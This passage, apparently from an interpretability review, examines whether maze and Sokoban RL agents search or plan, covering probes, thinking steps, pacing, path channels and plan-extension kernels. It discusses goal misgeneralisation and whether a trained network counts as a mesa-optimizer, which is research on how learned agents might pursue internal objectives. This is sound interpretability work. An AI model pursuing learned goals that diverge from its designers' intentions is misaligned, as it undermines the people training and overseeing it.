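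The "go up" and "go right" channels aren't enough to show that the network searches, even if they count as the scored candidates that the search criterion requires. Every policy network computes a score for each action before choosing one. For this to be search, the scores would have to come from working out where each move leads, and we can't tell from the channels how the network computed them.

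### Agents with several targets

The cheese policy responds to two targets, the cheese and the corner. A more recent study used Procgen's Heist, a game with up to four targets. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key and then a gem, and each key opens the way to the next target. The researcher trained a small feedforward network with five convolutions, which earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

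When the researcher removed the locks, the agent could go directly to any target, but it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. It followed the order it had learned, whether or not that order gave the shortest trip, so there is no sign here that the agent compared the distances to different targets.

This network also had no channels devoted to a single target, unlike the cheese network, where channel 55 appears to be devoted to cheese. The same channels were active for every target, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent collect the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. Negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent had yet to visit, and they moved close to zero as it collected each object. In a maze with four arms, setting the activations for three arms to zero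 sent the agent into the fourth every time.

Consistent choices between targets don't show how the network makes them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained convolutional agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in 8×8 mazes. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. They gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

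The scores describe the agent's choices, not how it computes them. An agent that maximised an internal objective would have such a ranking, and so would a network whose detectors responded more strongly to some shapes than to others.

Some of these agents trained on one object and then on another, and kept part of their preference for the first. Something similar may have happened to the cheese policy. The researcher who studied channel 121 guessed that the network learned to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and finished training before it had stopped tending toward the corner.

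### Is the mouse following shallow spatial heuristics?

One reading of these results is that the network combines a few simple spatial rules. It generally heads for the top right, turns towards cheese that is close, and uses nearby walls to choose between openings. This would explain the short range of the cheese's influence, the effect of straight-line distance, and the mouse's tendency to go to the corner when there is no cheese.

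Turner thought the architecture supported this kind of interpretation. A reader asked whether a larger network could learn an explicit path-finding method such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores outwards from a starting point in order of distance. Turner replied that this was "basically ruled out" without major changes to the architecture, because search is "very awkward to represent in deep conv nets".

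That claim is too strong for short routes. In a maze where every step has the same length, Dijkstra's algorithm amounts to a flood fill, and the network has enough layers to run one over short distances.

The reader also suspected that the network was too weak, or its training too narrow, for us to learn much from it about more capable agents. Turner answered that a network with a quarter of the channels had also learned to reach the cheese every time, so the larger one had more capacity than it needed. The reader predicted that training with cheese in more varied places would produce an agent that nearly always went to the cheese. Turner replied that even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner, but agreed that varying the cheese's position across the whole maze might produce something closer to such an agent.

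The mouse's skill in unfamiliar mazes is harder to explain on this reading. It regularly reaches the opposite corner, and a rule such as "go up or right whenever possible" would often lead it into dead ends. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested the same network on a maze where the mouse could go up or left, and left led closer to its target. The network assigned a probability of 96% to going left. This was only one maze, but the result fits the other evidence that the network's choices depend on the walls.

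Trim and Grayston also looked for the procedure behind this. They grouped the positions in a layer by how similar their activations were, then coloured the groups to see what each represented. In the second convolutional layer, they saw what might be the start of a flood fill, with a signal for "mouse goes right" spreading along one corridor and a signal for "mouse goes up" along another. They described the patterns as fuzzy and called for further investigation.

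Activations in that layer can depend on pixels at most four away, or about 1.6 squares, so any fill has barely begun. A simple detector of open squares next to the mouse could produce similar activations.

Halfway through the network, the patterns were harder to interpret. Trim and Grayston suggested that the network might be discarding information it no longer needs, such as short dead ends. That would resemble the first rounds of dead-end filling.

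A network that ignored short dead ends and otherwise tended to move towards the top-right corner would solve many mazes without comparing routes. It would fail at forks where a long dead end also leads towards that corner. Nobody has shown how often such forks occur in training, or which procedure the network actually uses.

One reader who made predictions for Turner proposed an experiment that could help. In a maze with two long branches that both end in the top-right region, the experimenter moves the cheese from one branch to the other. A network that traces routes should change its choice at the fork, while one that relies on nearby walls and a bias towards the corner should make the same choice both times. If the branches were too long for a flood fill to cover, a mouse that always chose correctly would have to be using a faster procedure.

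## Does a recurrent network beat a feedforward one at Sokoban?

Training a feedforward policy alongside a recurrent one on the same task can show what the feedforward policy loses by starting over at every timestep. Two groups have done this in Sokoban, where a bad move does more harm than in Maze because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The recurrent network did better both times. It finished only one to three percentage points ahead of the best feedforward network on ordinary levels, but it learned much faster and did much better on difficult ones.

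### How the DRC works

The recurrent network in both studies was the DRC, a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent network that uses gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control what stays in its memory. A ConvLSTM computes its gates with convolutions, so its memory is a grid laid out like the board.

Each ConvLSTM layer has a memory $c$, called the cell state, and an output $h$. Leaving out the bias terms, the layer updates them by

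$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(W * x), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

Here $x$ is everything the layer receives, $W * x$ is a convolution over it, $\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two grids. The gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ come from separate convolutions over $x$. The layer keeps its memory as it was where $f$ is near 1 and $i$ is near 0, and erases it where $f$ is near 0.

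A DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times, or N ticks, in each timestep. The layers have different weights from each other, but each layer reuses its own weights at every tick and every timestep. As Guez and colleagues describe it, a layer receives four inputs at each tick:

- The encoded picture of the board, which a small convolutional network computes once per timestep.
- The layer's own output from the previous tick.
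- The current output of the layer below. The bottom layer has nothing below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick instead.
- A summary of the whole board, called pool-and-inject. The network takes the largest value and the average of each channel in the layer's previous output, combines them using learned weights, and copies the result to every position.

Pool-and-inject can carry a fact across the board in one tick, such as whether a channel is active anywhere, but it can't directly convey where the channel is active. After the last tick, a dense layer of 256 units turns the top layer's output and the encoded picture into action probabilities.

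### Nine layers per timestep

A DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs three ticks per timestep. Its top layer feeds back into the bottom one, so a chain of operations can go through all three layers at each tick, or nine sequential layers per timestep. The network keeps its state, so each timestep can add another nine layers to the chain. The action can depend on a chain of 90 layers at the tenth timestep and 1,080 at the 120th, the usual limit for an episode.

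Without the feedback, a chain could only move up within a tick or stay at the same layer between ticks, so the longest chain would have five layers in the first timestep and grow by three with each later one. When Guez and colleagues removed the feedback connection, final performance was only slightly lower, though it varied more between runs. Much shorter chains therefore worked nearly as well on the levels they tested. Removing pool-and-inject slowed early learning but didn't change the final score.

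### The original comparison

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and several other networks on 900,000 "unfiltered" levels, which come straight from the level generator. They tested the networks on levels outside the training set. A training step is one move in the game.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (feedforward, with residual shortcuts) | 14% | 96% |
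| CNN (feedforward, plain convolutions) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates possible futures with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) without a spatial grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (builds a small tree of possible actions) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

After 20 million steps, the recurrent DRC was far ahead of the feedforward ResNet. After a billion, its lead had narrowed to three percentage points, but the ResNet still failed four times as often.

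The three networks with a built-in planning procedure did worse than both feedforward networks. The value iteration network, for example, keeps one value per square, but in Sokoban a square's value also depends on where the boxes are.

The LSTM without a spatial grid solved fewer levels than the CNN, so memory alone was not enough to beat it either. This LSTM has the same three layers and three ticks as the DRC(3,3), but it compresses the whole board into a list of 200 numbers.

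### A task closer to Maze

Guez and colleagues also tested navigation in a 32×32 gridworld, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on randomly placed square obstacles.

| Network | Solved after 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| Value iteration network | 80% | 97% |
| CNN | 3% | 90% |

Here the value iteration network's structure fits the task, and it learned fastest with only about 20,000 weights.

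The CNN might do worse in this gridworld partly because its receptive field is too small. Its eight convolutions give it a field 27 squares wide, so an activation in the last one can depend only on squares up to 13 away. The grid is 32 squares across, and the DRC's receptive field is about 42 squares wide after one timestep. Only the CNN's dense layers can combine information from squares too far apart for its convolutions, and those layers can't trace a route. The CNN still solved 90% of the grids, probably because most of them didn't require a long detour.

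### Stacking layers or repeating them

Guez and colleagues compared three networks that each apply ConvLSTM layers nine times per timestep. DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each, DRC(3,3) applies three layers three times each, and DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times.

On unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score, while DRC(1,9) was less effective. On the medium levels, which are more difficult, DRC(9,1) was again slower at first but solved 94% after a billion steps, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them but took ten hours.

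The number of layers mattered too. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) scored 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, scored 33.5 points lower. Both networks trained on levels with four boxes. When Guez and colleagues tested them on levels with seven, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). But DRC(3,3) also has more weights, so these results can't separate the effect of longer chains from that of a larger network.

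### The replication

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the comparison in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, training both networks for two billion steps on images with one pixel per square.

Their ResNet has nine blocks. Each block is a convolution followed by two residual steps, each made of a ReLU and another convolution. That makes 27 convolutions, all with 4×4 windows and no pooling. Their DRC(3,3) uses 3×3 windows in its recurrent layers and encodes the picture with two more convolutions.

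The published layer sizes are enough to work out how much computation each network can do before choosing a move:

| | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential convolutional layers per timestep | 11, of which 9 are recurrent | 27 |
| Elementary steps before the dense layer, by circuit depth | About 170 | About 350 |
| Width of the receptive field after one timestep | 25 squares | 82 squares |
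| Total weights | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Weights before the dense layer | 0.46 million | 1.43 million |
| State kept between timesteps | Yes | No |

The board is only ten squares wide, so by the ResNet's third block, every activation can depend on the whole board.

The scores after two billion steps were:

| Levels | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 59.4% |
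| Hard | 42.8% | 26.2% |

After one billion steps, the two networks solved 99.2% and 95.4% of the unfiltered levels, close to the original result. The medium and hard scores are lower than the original study's best, partly because these networks trained only on unfiltered levels. The scores are from one selected network of each kind. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained five of each and saw large swings during training, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight.

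### Depth and reach don't explain the gap

For a single decision, the ResNet has more layers, a wider receptive field and more weights than the DRC. If serial depth per forward pass limited performance in Sokoban, the ResNet should have outperformed the DRC.

The original study reported 52.6 million weights for the ResNet and about 2 million for the DRC, which would make it even more surprising that the ResNet performed worse. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues asked Guez and colleagues about the counts and learned that some were typographical errors.

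The DRC has a longer chain of serial computation than the ResNet only if we count earlier timesteps. Its recurrent layers match the ResNet's 27 convolutions after three timesteps. The median solution to an unfiltered training level takes 30 moves, by which time the DRC's chain can be 270 layers long. Its advantage may therefore come from the state it carries between timesteps.

### Does the advantage come from memory?

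The DRC keeps its state between timesteps, so it can continue a calculation while it walks towards a box. It also solves more medium levels if it has extra timesteps before its first move, which a network without memory couldn't use.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that the ResNet can't gain computing time by pacing back and forth, as the DRC seems to do. If the player walked in a loop without moving any boxes, the ResNet would receive the same input as before, and only a different random choice of action could break the loop.

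Keeping state between timesteps doesn't guarantee that a recurrent network beats a feedforward one. In the replication, DRC(1,1) did much worse than the ResNet. It runs only one recurrent layer per timestep, so its chain of serial computation takes 27 timesteps to become as long as the ResNet's. This result is less certain than the others because the replication failed to reproduce the original learning curve for DRC(1,1).

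The way Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels may also exaggerate the value of memory. They trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every timestep, and kept only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. Resetting the state turns this small network into a feedforward policy, and other feedforward networks might struggle with the same levels.

The hard levels come from a set made in the same way, but they include only levels that a DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts. This should put the recurrent network at a disadvantage. In the replication, the DRC still solved 42.8% of them and the ResNet solved 26.2%, so the choice of levels probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

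The network used to choose the medium levels solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels with only one ConvLSTM layer after its encoder and no memory between timesteps. Most unfiltered levels evidently need very little sequential computation per move, so a high score on them isn't strong evidence that a network plans far ahead.

### Does it come from reusing weights?

The DRC may also learn faster because it uses the same weights many times. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a recurrent Sokoban network in which certain channels store the directions boxes will move. Convolutions between these channels extend a stored route forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Once the network has learned such a convolution, it can apply it again at the next tick. A ResNet has separate weights in every layer, so it would have to learn a similar operation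 in several layers to extend a route equally far.

The comparison between DRC(9,1) and DRC(3,3) partly fits this explanation. DRC(9,1) doesn't reuse weights within a timestep, and it learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first. But it caught up on unfiltered levels and finished ahead on medium ones, so reusing weights across ticks isn't necessary for a high final score. DRC(9,1) still reuses its nine layers at every timestep, and we can't tell from this comparison how much that helps.

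### Does the ResNet just learn more slowly?

The replication's scores at four points in training suggest that much of the gap comes from how quickly each network learns:

| Training steps | Unfiltered: DRC(3,3) | Unfiltered: ResNet | Medium: DRC(3,3) | Medium: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
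| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The ResNet needed ten times as many steps as the DRC to solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and four times as many to solve 97.9%. On medium levels, the gap between the two networks fell from 29 points to 17 during training.

If the DRC were especially good at difficult levels, it should solve more of them than a ResNet that does equally well on easy ones. At a 95.4% success rate on unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC 47.9%. At 97.9%, the DRC led by 66.6% to 59.4%. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted many more points from training and found that both kinds of network followed the same curve, on medium levels and on hard ones. This suggests that the DRC has no special advantage on difficult levels, at least up to the ResNet's best score on unfiltered levels. The ResNet never scored high enough on those to be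 compared with the DRC at its best.

It is unclear whether more training would have closed the gap. The training updates had shrunk almost to zero by the end of the two billion steps, so continuing the same run would have changed little.

The original study found a similar pattern in Boxworld, a game in which the agent has to collect keys and open boxes in the right order, and a wrong choice can leave it stuck. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of levels, while the best ResNet, with a similar number of weights, solved about 50%. Several kinds of network eventually solved nearly all of the levels.

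The cause of the DRC's faster learning is still unclear. Memory and reused weights could both contribute, as could the DRC's other features, such as the gates, the board summary, and feeding the encoded picture to every layer at every tick. Tuning could also have contributed, because Guez and colleagues tuned their training settings for the DRC, although they tried several ResNet designs and kept the best. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tuned their settings on both networks, so unequal tuning is a less likely explanation for the gap in the replication.

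A cleaner test of memory would train two copies of DRC(3,3), one of which has its state reset after every timestep. Both would have the same layers, ticks and number of weights, so any difference in performance would come from keeping the state. The only state-reset network that Guez and colleagues trained was a DRC(1,1), which they used to choose the medium levels.

### Are there plans inside the ResNet?

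Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested whether the ResNet represents the moves it will make later. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The probe received the 1,024 activations at that square from all nine blocks.

The ResNet probe had an F1 score of 84.5%, and the equivalent probe on the DRC(3,3) scored about 84%. F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that the probe finds. The ResNet probe also predicted moves 50 timesteps ahead with 80% accuracy.

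The researchers then trained a separate probe on each layer. The predictions improved through the early and middle layers, where the best score was 63.9%. The probe on all layers did much better, so the researchers suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's didn't improve as an episode went on.

These scores suggest that a feedforward network can work out much of a long plan in one pass. They don't show that the ResNet acts on the plan, or how much of the plan the probe computed itself. With 1,024 inputs per square, the probe could combine scattered information about walls and boxes into a prediction that the network never makes.

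Bush and colleagues also report evidence that a ResNet agent plans in Sokoban and that DRC agents can plan without repeated ticks. Their definition of planning is looser than the search criterion, so their evidence doesn't show that the ResNet compares alternatives.

The results are encouraging for feedforward planning in general, but they don't carry over easily to the maze network. The Sokoban ResNet applies 27 convolutions to a board with 8×8 usable squares and keeps the grid at full resolution. The maze network applies fewer convolutions to larger mazes, and its pooling makes the grid coarser. A plan that the Sokoban network can compute in one forward pass could easily be too long for the maze network.

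## What does the recurrent Sokoban agent do with extra thinking steps?

Unlike a feedforward policy, a DRC can continue a calculation while the board stays the same. A simple test is therefore to make the agent wait before its first move and see whether it solves more levels.

### Making the agent wait

Guez and colleagues ran this test in 2019. At the start of each episode, they replaced the agent's actions with no-ops, which leave the board unchanged, while the network kept processing the same picture. Later studies call these thinking steps. Each one gives a DRC(3,3) three more ticks of three layers each, so six steps add 54 recurrent layers to the longest chain of operations before the first real move.

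Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, giving them up to ten extra thinking steps. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels, but an LSTM without a spatial grid didn't improve. Since extra time doesn't help every network with memory, the DRC must have learned a computation that gives better results when it runs longer.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues got almost the same result with their own DRC(3,3). With six thinking steps it solved a further 4.7% of medium levels, and the gain was slightly smaller with sixteen. Extra steps sometimes made the agent worse, as on one level from a public collection that it solved with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. An algorithm that always kept the best plan it had found wouldn't get worse with time, so the network apparently doesn't do this.

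They also tested the network on boards larger than the 10×10 ones in its training. Its dense layer accepts only that size, so they replaced it with a simple rule that combines next-action signals from all squares. The altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were longer than ten squares in both directions. For most sets of levels in the collection, two to four thinking steps helped a little and further steps did not, but one large level required 128 steps.

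### Which levels benefit

The levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but they were not the levels on which A*, a standard search algorithm, explored the most positions. If the network searched like A*, one would expect thinking steps to help most on the levels that are hardest for A*.

Thinking steps also made the agent less greedy. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent put its first box on a target four steps later on average when it had the extra time. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, reports that it also placed the second and third boxes later, but the fourth slightly sooner.

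In one such level, the agent without thinking steps first pushed a box one square to the right, which made it impossible to get another box to its target. With thinking steps, it dealt with a different box first and solved the level. Part of the gain could come from preventing a disastrous move in the first few timesteps. But even without thinking steps, the first box usually takes more than six timesteps to reach its target, so the extra time must often change what the agent does later.

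The training reward encourages greedy play because it penalizes every timestep, and a discount factor of 0.97 per timestep makes a reward 20 steps away worth only 54% as much as an immediate one. An agent can therefore score well by placing its boxes quickly, even if it solves slightly fewer levels.

The benefit of thinking steps appeared mostly in the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network learned better heuristics for the medium levels.

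These results show that the network uses the extra time, but not how. A reader of the forum post *Pacing outside the box* asked whether the network might just be extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper feedforward network would. Performance alone can't distinguish this from search, because both explanations predict that more layers of computation will help.

### Pacing

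The agent also sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a small loop without touching a box, which returns the board to an earlier state, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles happen early. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives a median starting point of timestep 4 and a mean of 8.3.

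If pacing is a way to get more computation, thinking steps should make it unnecessary. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles that began in the first five timesteps. They also recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, then reran those levels and made the agent wait for $N$ steps just before it would have started a cycle of $N$ steps. In at least 60% of cases, the agent's next 30 moves were the same as those it had made after the cycle.

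After a cycle, the agent also usually didn't need another. After an $N$-step cycle, 98.8% of episodes had no further cycle in the next $N$ steps, compared with 82.4% after $N$ thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to gain time by pacing. They thought it unlikely that the pacing was a bad habit that training had failed to remove, because the ResNet, which would get stuck if it walked in loops, almost never walks in them.

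A weaker explanation fits the same data. If the network has to choose a move before its plan is complete, it may wander until the plan is ready. In a small test level with two equally good routes to a box, the agent took three steps to the right before a probe found a connected route in its activations. That route went left, and the agent turned round. A probe for pacing also did badly, which suggests that the network has no clear signal for whether it is in a cycle. On this explanation, the network still gets useful computation from the loops, but it has no separate strategy for seeking it.

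### Reading the plan

To find the plan, the researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state, including one that predicts box movements in the same way as the ResNet probe. They then changed the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that made a probe predict a different direction:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the new direction, and $\alpha$ is the score that this direction has to reach. If the score is already high enough, the activations stay the same. The intervention works if the agent then makes the new move.

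| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, on average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Whether the agent is pacing | 31.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

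Only the box probe strongly affects behaviour. Its average success rate includes attempts to make the agent push a box against a wall where it could never reach a target, and the agent doesn't carry these out. The best-case figure comes from trying all three directions the box would not otherwise have taken and counting a success if any of them works. This excludes the hopeless pushes, but three attempts also make success more likely, so the fairest figure is probably between the two.

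The plan grew during thinking steps. The probe predicted movements on more squares, the chains of predicted moves starting at the boxes became longer, and the predictions became more accurate.

The network also keeps revising its plan. In an almost empty level, the researchers dictated a box's route for four timesteps, and the agent followed it. As soon as they stopped, the agent switched to a route with fewer turns.

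Taufeeque and colleagues called this conclusive evidence of a causal plan, but "very little evidence in favor of search". The probe sometimes showed one route and later another, but they couldn't find several plans represented at the same time, or any values for choosing between them. A separate probe predicted the network's estimate of future reward very well, probably because that estimate mostly depends on how many squares the agent still has to cross. This probe did not show a value for each possible plan. Based on the behavioural results, they thought search was likely, but they couldn't rule out heuristics that look several steps ahead.

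### Plans that improve tick by tick

Bush and colleagues trained a different DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps. They used probes to predict the direction in which a box will leave a square and the direction from which the agent will next enter that square. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, and did much better than a probe that used the board directly. A probe this small could hardly compute the route, so the network must have done most of the calculation.

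They then gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after every tick. The predictions improved over these ticks. In individual levels, several chains of predicted moves grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This looks like bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem towards the middle.

In other examples, the network's plan for a box first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. Sometimes the network also changed which target it assigned to which box. Bush and colleagues treat these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. This evidence is suggestive, but the examples were selected, and a change of plan doesn't show what caused it.

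Their interventions are stronger evidence. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added a probe's "never" signal to squares on the short route and a direction signal at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent takes the long route | Random change, agent's route | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random change, box's route |
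|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route.

Bush and colleagues also tested the network after every million steps of training, up to 50 million. The more accurately the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given thinking steps. This correlation is what one would expect if the plans were responsible for the gain, though both could have improved simply because the network was getting better at the game.

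A more recent experiment gives a rough check on how easy these plans are to find. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it formed plans, without showing them the original results. On average, the AI agents recovered 75.8% of the findings from Bush and colleagues. They did best on the probe results but did not find the bidirectional planning. This isn't fully independent support for the original findings, because Chung worked on both studies and the AI models may have seen the original paper in training.

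### Path channels

The probes don't show how the network produces its plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked this out from the weights of the 2024 study's network in *Interpreting learned search*. The work appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network has three layers of 32 channels each. Examining all 96 showed that individual channels, now called path channels, contain the plan, so it can be read without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is highly active at every square from which the agent will push a box to the right.

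| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unexplained | 21 | No clear meaning |

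The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some box and agent channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This split lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it, a long-term channel holds the "down" until the first push is over, and the signal then passes to a short-term channel.

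To find out which channels carry the plan between timesteps, the researchers removed the memory from some of them by replacing their activations with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

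The agent-movement channels copy the planned box route, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and add a route from the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, and the dense layer turns this into a move. Editing the two kinds of next-action channel caused the agent to make the new move 98.9% and 99.7% of the time. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2% of the time, probably because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

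### How the network extends a path

The first convolutions mark the start of a route at each box and the end of a route at each target. Small sets of weights called plan-extension kernels then lengthen the routes. When a square is active in the "box right" channel, a straight kernel activates the next square to the right. Another extends the route backwards from the target towards the box. Turning kernels pass the activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight ahead.

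Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, a representation of how each action changes the game state. Negative signals from walls, boxes and targets stop a route from growing through them.

A small level shows how this works. A is the agent, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall.

```
# # # # # # # # #
# A . # # # # # #
# . B . . . . T #
# # . # # # # # #
# # . # # # # # #
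# # # # # # # # #
```

The agent can push the box right from the square on its left, or down from the square above it. Five pushes to the right solve the level, but a single push down makes it unsolvable, because the agent can never get below the box to push it back up.

The table below simplifies the calculation so that every update extends a route by one square. The five "box right" entries are the box's square and the four open squares to its right. The three "box down" entries are the box's square and the two open squares below it. A plus marks an active square and a minus marks a negative activation.

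| Update | Box right | Box down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | + 0 0 0 + | + 0 0 |
| 1 | + + 0 + + | + + 0 |
| 2 | + + + + + | + + − |
| 3 | + + + + + | + − − |
| 4 | + + + + + | 0 − − |

The agent extends the route to the right from both ends, and the two parts join after two updates. Extending it only from the box would have taken four updates. The route down meets a wall, which produces a negative activation at the bottom of the corridor. The backward kernel then carries this value up the corridor until "down" is no longer active at the box.

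The network can do this quickly because each of its three layers has its own path channels and can extend a route by a square. In principle, a route could therefore grow by up to nine squares from each end in one timestep. The actual timing differs from the table because the real kernels use continuous values and the network's first convolutions already mark a few squares of each route.

### How one path wins

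The trained network can also backtrack from a dead end, as in the example. In a 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back towards the junction and weakened the route. A different branch then grew from the junction and met the route coming from the box.

When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network kept a route that went through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative activations in short-term channels also have other functions, which may explain the lower figure.

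If neither branch is a dead end, an active short-term channel for one direction suppresses the channels for the others at the same square, so a small difference in strength grows until only one remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down, both were active at first, but "down" was slightly stronger and soon suppressed "right". When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

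This mechanism appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks trained from different random starting points also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

The network can keep computing for as long as the episode lasts, but its learned weights limit how far it can plan. Activations weaken as a route gets longer, and the network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15, which are bigger than any it trained on. A 20% increase in the weights that maintain the hidden state let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, but a 40% increase could make the activations chaotic and trap the plan in a loop.

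### Does it meet the search criterion?

The agent meets the part of the criterion that requires a represented target. Eight channels mark targets and other objects, and the backward routes begin at the targets. This part is easy to meet because the targets are visible in the picture.

In 2024, the researchers couldn't find two plans represented at once. The later study found them in the path channels, where both routes around an open area were active in the same tick. But these were routes for a single box. The network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a sequence of moves.

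The evidence that the agent evaluates routes is the weakest part of the case that it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations work like a value function, a measure of how good each option is, because they pass information along a route and determine which route survives. The activations for a blocked route do weaken, but the same activations also represent the route itself, and they don't measure its length, even though every extra step reduces the reward.

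Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares from box to target, and set the network's hidden state so that each route had two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter. Normally both routes start growing at the same time, so the shorter one connects first. The network therefore usually chooses short routes because they connect first, as in a flood fill, and not because it compares their lengths.

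The network clearly meets the choice criterion. Competition between channels leaves one route, changing the weights involved changes the outcome, and the surviving route controls the agent's moves.

Whether this counts as search depends on what the evaluation must measure. The network searches for box routes if its scores only have to separate routes that reach a target from routes that don't. A stricter definition would require the scores to measure how well each complete plan serves the objective, and nobody has shown that they do. The 2025 study calls the network a mesa-optimizer, but the conference slides describe only "sort of a value function", and the abstract of the ICLR version calls the method a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

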